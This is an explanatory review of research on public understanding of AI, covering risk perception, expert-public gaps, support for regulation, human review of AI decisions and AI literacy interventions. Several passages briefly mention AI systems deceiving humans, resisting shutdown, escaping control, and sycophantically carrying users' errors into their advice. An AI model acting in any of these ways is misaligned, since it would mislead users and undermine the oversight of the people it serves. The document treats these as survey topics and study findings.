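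| How magical AI seems | 0.65 lower |
| Awe at AI | 0.70 lower |
| Openness to AI products and services | 0.20 lower |

People who knew less about AI thought it was less capable and feared it more, yet they were slightly more open to using it. Willingness to use AI is therefore a poor guide to whether someone fears it. The link between low knowledge and openness became stronger after adjusting for perceived capability and fear. Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works, and that the resulting awe makes them want to use it.

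Test scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in fear and 2% in perceived capability. The fear score combined different worries, including that AI will turn against humans and that it will make people lose the ability to connect with each other. The capability questions covered tasks such as composing a song and piloting a plane, not whether people thought AI could do anything dangerous.

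The study reports how test scores were related to how capable people thought AI was and to how much they feared it. This doesn't show whether people who think AI is more capable fear it less. Among people with the same score, those who thought AI more capable could still have feared it more.

We also can't conclude that learning about AI made people less worried. The researchers measured people's knowledge but didn't teach them anything, so people who dislike AI may have read less about it. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2024 study by Lee and others that found the opposite pattern, with people who had more education and knew more about ChatGPT tending to see greater risks.

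One of the seven studies is relevant to the idea that people imagine AI has a human-like mind. Tully and colleagues suggest that people who know little about AI assume it must have human qualities, such as a sense of humour, to do tasks that require those qualities in a person. They randomly assigned 1,006 people to consider either tasks that seem to need such qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, or tasks from the same fields that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. Compared with people who knew more about AI, those who knew less preferred AI over a human more strongly for the first kind of task and less strongly for the second. This fits the explanation, but the researchers varied the tasks rather than people's beliefs about minds, and they asked about preferences, not danger.

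### Does less knowledge mean more use?

The claim that people who know less use AI more also depends on the kind of AI. In another of the seven studies, 401 online workers took the test and reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four, which included image generators and health apps.

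| Estimated chance of not having used the tool | Very low test score | Very high test score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | 27% | 35% |
| The other four kinds | 50% | 82% |

("Very low" and "very high" mean two standard deviations below and above the average.)

For writing assistants, the link between knowledge and use was too weak to distinguish from chance until Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same factors as the original study, so there may be a small link. For the other tools, the link was strong with or without that adjustment.

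Careless answers could produce much the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and has an 80% chance of claiming to have used any given tool, because only one of the five possible answers is "never". That is somewhat higher than the roughly two thirds of participants who said they had used a writing assistant, and much higher than the 22% to 35% who said they had used each of the other tools. Tully and colleagues used an attention check and adjusted for general knowledge, which should have reduced this effect but may not have eliminated it.

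Random answers could also affect the results on fear, because they would average 4 on a seven-point scale. If attentive people averaged less than that, people who answered at random would appear to know less and fear more.

### Why experts see less risk than the public

Brauner and colleagues compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany. Theirs is an early version of *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). Each person rated 15 scenarios, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might do in the next ten years. The scenarios ranged from creating many jobs to seeing humans as a threat. These are the average ratings, on a scale from −100 to +100:

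| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| How likely it is | 25 | 13 |
| Risk to them personally | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall, how good or bad it would be | −4 | −20 |

The experts expected more from AI and saw less risk in it. The differences are modest compared with the spread of individual ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 60 points in both groups.

The groups also seemed to weigh risk and benefit differently. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, describes this as the use of different "internal formulas". The study estimated both:

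- Experts: overall rating = −10.1 + 0.623 × benefit − 0.195 × risk
- Public: overall rating = −3.6 + 0.703 × benefit − 0.361 × risk

Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the experts, and about twice as much for the public. But this doesn't explain why the public's overall ratings were lower. If we put each group's average ratings of risk and benefit into the other group's formula, we get:

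| | Experts' formula | Public's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings of risk and benefit | −4 | 0 |
| Public's ratings of risk and benefit | −20 | −20 |

If the public had weighed risks and benefits the way the experts did, their overall view would still have been just as negative. The groups disagreed overall because they saw different amounts of risk and benefit in the scenarios, and differences in how they weighed the two mattered little.

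It's less clear why the experts and the public saw different amounts of risk. Expertise may have changed the experts' beliefs, but people who are hopeful about AI are also more likely to choose careers in it. The experts were younger than the public sample, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51, and 93 of the 119 were men. The researchers recruited many of the experts through their own contacts, and about a quarter of the roughly 450 people they approached ended up in the study.

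General feelings about AI may also shape specific beliefs. Among the public, people who saw more benefit in AI tended to see much less risk (a correlation of −0.64), even though a powerful technology could easily have a lot of both. Petrova explains this as the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge things they like as both useful and safe. If so, someone who dislikes AI might rate its risks as high because of that dislike, and correcting a belief about how it works might not change the rating much.

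Beliefs about what AI will do were only weakly related to perceived risk. Members of the public who thought their scenarios more likely also saw slightly more risk in them (a correlation of 0.21) and slightly more benefit (0.14). Part of this may be due to which scenarios people happened to get, since they rated different ones. Experts who expected more from AI also saw more benefit (0.40). The correlation between their expectations and perceived risk (0.14) was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but there were too few experts to rule out a link as strong as the public's.

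### A gap is not always a mistake

The experts and the public could both have been right about their own risk. A researcher with a secure job in AI may have less to lose from it than a translator whose customers could switch to a chatbot. It is also too early to check their answers about the scenarios. The researchers collected the data in early 2023, according to Petrova, so the ten-year period isn't over.

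The experts thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control, but much more likely that it would favour certain groups of people. Both groups saw serious danger in criminals using AI. The experts' ratings also varied more from one scenario to the next, while the public found most scenarios fairly risky. This could be because the experts knew enough to tell the scenarios apart. But AI experts aren't necessarily experts in loneliness or crime, and 62 of the 119 experts described themselves only as well informed or as having basic knowledge.

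Experts' lower estimates of risk also aren't a neutral standard for judging the public's, because people who build or study AI may gain money and standing if others believe in its benefits. Some experts may gain attention by warning about its risks.

Stanford's AI Index 2026, an annual report on the state of AI, shows a similar gap. Its figures come from a 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts (Rossi, 2026, *When experts and the public see AI differently*). The experts were more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on society in almost every area. The gap was about 28 percentage points for arts and entertainment and smaller for the environment and criminal justice. It was narrow in areas that depend on trust and social cohesion because few people in either group were optimistic about them.

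Being optimistic about AI's effects is also different from thinking its risks are low. A doctor can expect AI to improve most patients' care and still think it has a small chance of causing a disaster. She would count as an optimist on Pew's question, but might count as worried in a survey about the worst that AI could do.

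## Do these beliefs change support for oversight?

Most Americans want AI regulated, and many of them incorrectly describe how it works. People who know more about AI tend to want somewhat stricter rules, but support also depends on how risky they think AI is, their politics and whom they trust.

Oversight here means either outside rules and tests for AI systems or human review of their decisions. Human review depends on the belief that a competent person will notice when a machine is wrong. An experiment with teachers suggests that this belief is less dependable than it sounds.

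### How many people want rules

In the Rutgers survey, 59% of Americans said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of respondents, including 53% of Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

Most of the 59% who want strict regulation can't have an accurate idea of what a chatbot does. In the Searchlight survey, only 28% said that it guesses the next words from patterns it learned. Even if all of them wanted strict regulation, they would make up less than half of the 59%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different people about a year apart, but people clearly don't need to understand what a chatbot does to want rules.

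People's beliefs about what AI systems are doing could still have some effect on their support for oversight. Searchlight's data are public, so anyone could check whether people who think a chatbot looks up its answers want more or less regulation than those who think it guesses words. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

The level of support depends on the wording, and some organisations that pay for surveys want a particular answer. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, published a survey of 2,000 American adults from autumn 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. People rated each approach separately, so they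 could support both. The survey also asked about dangers including human extinction, and those questions may have raised support if they came first.

In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies, and the option with required safeguards won all six comparisons. The safeguards would stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the option without regulation put all the responsibility on users. An opponent of regulation would probably have described that option more favorably.

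People can also agree that AI should be safe without having to give anything up. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. In it, 90% said it was important to verify that AI products for children are safe before children use them. But respondents disagreed about how far regulation should go, and they wanted the United States to stay dominant in AI.

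In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested which trade-offs people would make in regulating AI. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. People picked safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features.

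The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. The whole gap must come from the other 57%, where people therefore chose safety by about 21 points, or roughly 60% to 40%. This preference is clear, but weaker than one might expect from the 90% in the Fathom survey. In China, the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance.

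### Does knowing more make people stricter?

The Future of Life Institute's survey tested people's AI knowledge by asking whether AI could already do things such as translate correctly or run a successful company. It then compared their views on two kinds of future AI, one as good as human experts and one far better than any human. The table shows how many people thought developers should never build such a system, or should build it only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe.

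| Score on the quiz | Share of people | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16 right) | 24% | 71% | 72% |
| Moderate (8–11 right) | 61% | 58% | 64% |
| Low (0–7 right) | 15% | 45% | 49% |

These are big differences, but the quiz gave points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Fewer than half of people got either of these right. So a high score partly means believing that AI already does alarming things, and people who believe this understandably want more caution. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of AI knowledge, such as knowing how a model produces text.

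Careless answers may have widened the gap too. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to agree that the risks were good reasons not to build expert-level AI, but they were also more likely to agree with most of the reasons for building it. For example, 91% of high scorers and 68% of low scorers thought curing diseases was a good reason. Some low scorers may have clicked at random, which would make them seem to agree less with almost everything. It's also possible that people who know more see both sides more clearly.

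The results were different for self-reported knowledge. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge generally supported regulation, but they were more willing to let technology companies decide how to develop AI. Among them, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. Researchers who only ask people how much they know about AI could therefore easily conclude that knowledge makes people more relaxed about it.

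Heavy users also trust companies more. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked whose judgment on AI regulation people would trust more. Overall, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company's chief executive and 40% weren't sure. Daily users preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who scored higher on a quiz about AI were more supportive of regulation, even after adjusting for how risky they thought AI was. But the quiz had only three questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. Someone who follows the news could get all three right without knowing how a language model works.

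Training in AI doesn't seem to make people want more government regulation in general. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI. The students were much keener on using AI, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, and somewhat more likely to say it should be "carefully managed". But the two groups differed by only 0.02 points on whether the government should regulate it.

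However, the students distinguished more between uses. They were much more likely than the public to want government regulation of autonomous weapons and of AI that predicts crime, while the public gave similar answers for most uses. The students' training may have taught them where the dangers are, but they were also younger, richer and less individualistic than the public, and 81% were men.

### Telling people something new

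Experiments that give people information are a better way to find out whether beliefs affect support. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) showed some people news about how technology would affect routine or white-collar jobs. On average, the news changed support for regulation only modestly, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and became more supportive. Perhaps they found it easier to see what the news meant for workers. But Heinrich and Witko didn't randomly assign knowledge, so some other difference between more and less knowledgeable people could explain the result.

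Just asking people to think harder may do little to change their views of AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which some officials first thought about children born in their community today. This had no reliable effect on whether they expected AI to be good or bad for the country by 2100. The prompt contained no new information about AI, and the question was about AI's effects rather than policy.

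A talk can apparently change people's views about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The median estimate of the probability, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. After the event, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates the most.

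Still, people who spend an evening at such a talk aren't typical, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests. The study didn't compare them with people who heard a different talk, and some of the audience may have given the answer they thought the speakers wanted. Agreeing that something is a global priority is also easier than supporting a particular law.

None of these studies tests Ruthenis's idea that people would worry more if they learned how little developers understand their own models. Lundgren and Tallberg come closest, finding that people who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable preferred safety to innovation more strongly. But they asked about consequences for society, and a person could think that engineers fully understand how a chatbot works and still have no idea how it will affect the job market. To test Ruthenis's idea, researchers could tell a random half of participants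 that developers can't fully explain their models' answers, then ask everyone which rules they support.

### Risk, politics and trust

Perceived risk is one of the best predictors of support for strict rules. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. After adjusting for politics, trust and other factors, people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher scored about half a standard deviation higher on support for slowing AI down, and 0.59 higher on support for bans.

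That link may exaggerate the effect of perceived risk, because the questions overlap. Someone who agrees that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" is unlikely to oppose a ban on building AI smarter than humans. People who already dislike AI companies may also rate AI as risky for that reason.

Even if the link is entirely causal, it doesn't explain why people who know more want stricter rules. In the study by Tully and colleagues, people who scored higher on knowledge tests feared AI slightly less (a correlation of about −0.1). If support falls by about half as much as fear does, the effect of knowledge on support through fear would be about −0.05. That is too small to detect in most surveys, and it would lower support rather than raise it. Either knowledge is connected to support in some other way, or the quizzes are measuring different things.

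General values seem to matter more than whether people expect to benefit from AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues built a statistical model that explained about 20% of the variation in support for government regulation. It explained only 8% when they removed the effects of four broad values, such as individualism and scepticism about technology, but 19% when they removed only the effect of perceived benefits. Older and more conservative people were less keen on both AI and government regulation of it, so disliking AI doesn't always lead people to want rules.

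Evidence on whether political views affect support is mixed, perhaps again because the survey questions were worded differently. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which models a 2023 German survey, found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between ideology and support, but they asked whether AI "requires regulation" without saying who would regulate it. A conservative might agree with that and still say no when a question mentions the government.

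Trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend on who is in power. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of people in Pew's February 2026 survey had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. This share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose 20 points to 74% among Democrats. A Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the surveys, which explains these opposite changes better than anything people might have learned about AI.

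Many people must therefore want regulation from a government they don't trust to do it well. Distrust of companies may help explain why. About six in ten people in the Pew survey also lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Verasight's *AI Regulation* (2026) found that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether an AI model is safe.

Bullock and colleagues found almost no overall correlation (−0.05) between trust in governments and support for slowing AI down. People who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and people who trust those tend to oppose restrictions. Among people with similar trust in companies and in AI, those who trusted governments more were more supportive of slowing AI down. The researchers mostly measured whether people believe governments have the power to regulate AI, so this result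 may largely reflect people's support for rules they think could work.

Fear of job loss is probably one reason people support regulation, as the experiment by Heinrich and Witko suggests, but it doesn't seem to be the main one. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support didn't vary by occupation, though this could be because people in every occupation are equally worried about their jobs. For AI in the workplace, people also had no clear preference between rules written by governments and rules written by technology firms. If fear of job loss were the main reason for their support, we might expect them to want government involved there most of all.

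### Will the reviewer notice?

Many rules also rely on a person to check an AI's decisions. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Human oversight is popular too. Rutgers found that Americans are somewhat comfortable with AI having a role in decisions as long as it doesn't have the final say.

For this to work, the reviewer must be able to see that a decision is wrong and be willing to change it. The translator can't recognize a wrong decision in most of her accounts. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made wrong decisions easy to recognize so that they could test whether reviewers were willing to change them.

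Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's five answers to an exercise and a list of the right ones. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, and the teachers learned that either a colleague or an AI had given it. For some teachers, the student had four answers right and deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh. For others, the student had one right and deserved 2, so the mark was too generous. The teachers then gave their own marks. The table shows how far these were, on average, from what the student deserved.

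| | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (deserved 8, got 5) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too generous (deserved 2, got 5) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who accepted the 5 would have been three points out. So teachers corrected only about half of the error in harsh marks on average, even with the right answers in front of them, and slightly less when they thought the mark came from an AI. For generous marks, the difference between the labels could easily be due to chance. Whichever label they saw, teachers ended up further from the right mark when the mark they were shown was too generous than when it was too harsh, perhaps because they didn't like taking marks away from a student.

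Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 22%, or 0.3 points, after adjusting for factors such as the teachers' subject and region. The unadjusted difference in the table is 0.2 points, or 14%. Either way, the effect is small for one student, but it could add up if an AI marks thousands of exams too harshly.

### Experience didn't help much

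The teachers had about 20 years of experience on average, and the effect of the AI label didn't vary reliably with experience. Monash Business School emphasises that teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the most likely to defer to a harsh AI. The paper found a clear effect in each of these groups but not in their counterparts. But a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another doesn't show that the effect differs between them, and Goulas and colleagues advise interpreting these comparisons cautiously.

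The teachers' confidence with technology was also self-rated, so it doesn't show that knowing more about AI makes people worse reviewers. Half the teachers rated themselves 4 or higher on a scale from −5 to +5.

It also isn't clear why teachers deferred to the AI. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took its strictness as a sign of competence. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's, whether the marks were harsh or generous. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

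The task included a list of right answers, which teachers don't have in most real marking. Without one, they might rely more on the AI or read the work more carefully. The teachers also saw only one exercise, and no real student's mark depended on it.

The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made the opposite mistake and gave an AI's estimates too little weight. By contrast, DHInsights describes a study from the Basque Country in which doctors failed to notice that an AI had misclassified patients. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors didn't notice that it was useless. They did about as badly as non-professionals in an earlier study. So a rule can't assume that an expert will lean in one particular direction.

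### When checking makes things worse

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling correct AI decisions. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases, and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes but wrongly overturns 3% of its correct decisions.

| Mistakes before review | Mistakes caught | Correct decisions overturned | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 24 | 124 |
| 50 | 25 | 29 | 54 |
| 10 | 5 | 30 | 35 |

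The same reviewer improves a poor system and makes a good one worse. In general, if the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the reviewer catches a share *c* of those mistakes and overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions, review reduces mistakes only when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

The reviewer in the example would need to catch more than 57% of the mistakes if there were 50 in 1,000 cases, and even catching all of them wouldn't be enough if there were only 10. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and preventing one wrongful arrest may be worth several needless delays.

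A rule that only requires a qualified person to sign off on each decision therefore doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. Requiring evidence of how often reviewers catch errors and how often they create them would be more useful. An employer could measure both by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work. People affected by a decision could also have a right to appeal. Appeals might catch some of the unfairly low marks that teachers let stand, since those students have a good reason to complain, but they wouldn't catch marks that are too generous.

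Review may be most useful when the person has information the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists more information about the patient improved their accuracy on average. Some of the Greek teachers made a similar point about marking. One asked whether an AI could know that a student had been ill, or that the class had missed lessons because the teacher was away.

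## What makes people's beliefs about AI more accurate?

People's beliefs about AI can become more accurate without their decisions getting any better. Suppose the translator learns that the chatbot often gets foreign-currency invoices wrong. She may still rely on it for those invoices because she is in a hurry, or she may do them herself and make just as many mistakes. Her books are no more accurate in either case. Researchers have tried to correct people's understanding of the system, their knowledge of where it fails and their view of their own skill. These attempts have changed people's beliefs more often than the accuracy of their final decisions.

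### Telling people what a language model is

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* tested whether short videos could change how people think of language models. In the study, presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers, 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of three videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described which tasks suit them, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

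| Type of capacity | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video made models seem more like minds. People who watched the machine video, which explained how a model works, gave much the same ratings as people who had watched nothing, but felt more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. Watching any of the videos also made people surer of their ratings, so a five-minute explanation can make people more confident in beliefs it hasn't changed. The study can't show whose ratings were most accurate, because there is no agreed measure of how far a language model "knows things".

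In August 2025, the researchers ran a follow-up with 604 people to see whether the videos also affected how much people relied on AI. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of its answers were right. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. For example, one answer was that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, followed by the claim that diving there is banned.

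The companion video again raised people's ratings of models' mental capacities, but it didn't make them rely on Theta more. All four groups chose Theta's answer 74% to 77% of the time. By contrast, the black-box presentation in the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux led fewer people to delegate everything to the AI. That presentation was part of the system people were using, whereas people watched these videos before they had seen Theta.

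The machine video made people warier of contradictions. Those who watched it accepted 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all participants. This couldn't improve their accuracy much, because Theta's right answers were inconsistent as often as its wrong ones. In ordinary use, contradictions may be a better sign that an answer is wrong.

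### Showing people its mistakes

Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju, who ran the logic tutorial described earlier, also tried letting people find an AI's mistakes for themselves. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and the words that had most influenced it, and could then change their mind. The AI was a text classifier, much simpler than today's chatbots, and judged eight out of ten reviews correctly.

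Between two sets of ten reviews, 177 of the participants debugged the AI on eight other reviews. They corrected the words it had highlighted, judged whether its answer was right, and then learned what they had missed. The exercise was meant to teach them when to trust the AI.

| | Before debugging | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it | 34% | 28% |
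| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Debugging didn't make people's beliefs more accurate either. They thought the AI got about six out of ten reviews right both before and after debugging. The fall in accuracy was statistically reliable, but the falls in reliance were less certain. Tiredness may also have contributed to these falls, since the study took 51 minutes on average and this comparison is only with the same people's earlier results.

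He et al. suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early gave people a bad first impression, which they failed to revise. Among people who debugged the AI's wrong answers first, the share of their own wrong answers that they corrected when the AI was right fell from 43% to 29%. But the differences between groups that saw the tasks in different orders could easily be due to chance.

The choice of examples may matter more than their order. The AI was wrong on four of the eight debugging tasks used in training, but on only two of every ten reviews in the main task. Someone who treated the training as a fair sample would have concluded that the AI was wrong half the time. The logic tutorial had the same flaw, with wrong advice on two of its four problems. Trainers have good reason to show plenty of mistakes, but they should also tell people how often the AI makes them in actual use.

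### Teaching people which tasks to avoid

People can use a warning better if they know which tasks it applies to. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) proposed two measures of whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the AI's mistakes that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right answers on tasks that fit the pattern.

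Suppose the chatbot makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 bookkeeping entries, and 30 of them are among the 75 entries in foreign currencies. The foreign-currency pattern has a coverage of 30%, and its error ratio is 30 mistakes divided by 45 correct entries, or 0.67. If the partners stop using the chatbot for foreign currencies, they avoid those 30 mistakes but have 75 entries to do by hand. A vaguer pattern such as "difficult entries" might cover nearly all the mistakes, but it would also rule out so many correct answers that nobody would follow it.

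In a set of 4,900 school maths problems, sorted by the skill each one tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which covered 38% of its mistakes. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11%, so a user who learned it perfectly would still be unprepared for the other 89%. As models improve, there may be fewer patterns to teach and less benefit from teaching them.

To test the teaching itself, the researchers asked 20 people whether they would use an AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then taught them about the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting where it would fail, but not in every subject:

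| Subject | Predictions right before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions of the model's behaviour to questions those descriptions didn't fit. The overall gain is only modest evidence that such lessons would work for the public, because the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and they answered the same questions both times.

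Hussein Mozannar and others had taught people the same patterns in 2023 and found that they answered no more questions correctly with the AI's help. Both results can be true, because someone who correctly expects the AI to get a sociology question wrong may not know the answer either.

### Lessons in AI literacy

A broader lesson produced more encouraging results in a French school. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave some pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils also practised checking answers and improving their questions. Two days later, they worked on six science problems with a chatbot. They could use a suggested prompt for each problem, but half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

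| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that left out information | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59% | 28% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. The workshop seems to have improved their judgment, their behaviour and, slightly, their final results. This may be because the pupils practised dealing with poor answers as well as being told about them, but the study didn't test the two parts of the workshop separately.

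The researchers assigned whole classes to groups by timetable and didn't measure science ability beforehand, so the workshop group may simply have been better at science. The test also came too soon to show whether the effect lasts. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

The pupils' ratings of their familiarity with ChatGPT and their trust in it barely changed after the workshop, and such ratings had almost no correlation with final scores (0.01). A researcher who relied on a questionnaire would have missed most of the workshop's apparent effect.

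AI literacy training may help less when the mistake starts with the user. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied conversations in which people's errors spread into the AI's advice, making both the advice and people's final work worse. Training people in AI literacy and prompting made the AI less likely to repeat their wrong rankings directly, but it didn't stop their errors from spreading. If this is common, less skilled users may actually get worse advice from the same system, because they give it more mistakes to build on.

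### Letting the AI show its doubts

Developers could have the AI warn people when a particular answer may be wrong, instead of teaching them in advance. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these are a fairly good guide to whether it is right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

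People rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at this. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

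In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. People were more confident in the model's answers when the wording was more confident. When the researchers then analyzed only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

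This was a simulation, since no participant saw only matching phrases. People who did might learn to take them more seriously or stop noticing them. The method also works only if the model's probabilities are a good guide to its accuracy.

Even with matching phrases, people didn't answer the multiple-choice questions any better. Across the experiments with these questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. The warning would be more useful to someone who can get help elsewhere. If the chatbot marks a tax entry as doubtful, the translator can leave it for the accountant.

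### Telling people how good they are

People who know how good they are at a task should be better at deciding when to use AI for it. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, tested whether feedback could teach people to judge their own ability. In the main study, 159 people guessed whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year and rated their confidence in each guess. After each of the first 20 guesses, they learned whether they had been right and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. They also saw a summary comparing their average confidence with their accuracy.

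They then made 20 more guesses without this feedback. One group worked alone, another guessed before seeing the AI's answer and confidence, and the third got AI help that depended on how confident and accurate its members had been. The table shows their accuracy and calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between how sure people were and how often they were right.

| | Accuracy, first 20 | Accuracy, next 20 | Calibration error, first 20 | Calibration error, next 20 |
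|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 60% | 19 points | 19 points |
| Guess first, then see the AI's answer | 63% | 70% | 19 points | 9 points |
| Adapted AI help | 61% | 67% | 22 points | 13 points |

The feedback did not help people who worked alone. Of these 53 people, 42 were overconfident in the first round and 44 in the second. People improved only with the AI's help, and those in the group that guessed first improved largely because they adopted its answers and its confidence. The people in that group who had been overconfident ended up agreeing with 88% of the AI's answers, and when it was wrong, they were also wrong 86% of the time.

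Since everyone received the feedback, the study can't show whether it changed how much people relied on the AI. Cau and Spano describe a 2024 study by Ma and others in which similar feedback improved people's self-confidence and their results with AI, but didn't lead them to rely on it appropriately.

One reason may be that feedback like this mainly shows people their average accuracy. Someone who is right 62% of the time could reduce her calibration error to zero by claiming 62% confidence in every guess. Like the translator with her receipts, she might still not know which ones to hand over.

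People who rated their own AI literacy higher weren't more accurate either, though before the first round they expected to score about 11 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale.

### Why ordinary use is a poor teacher

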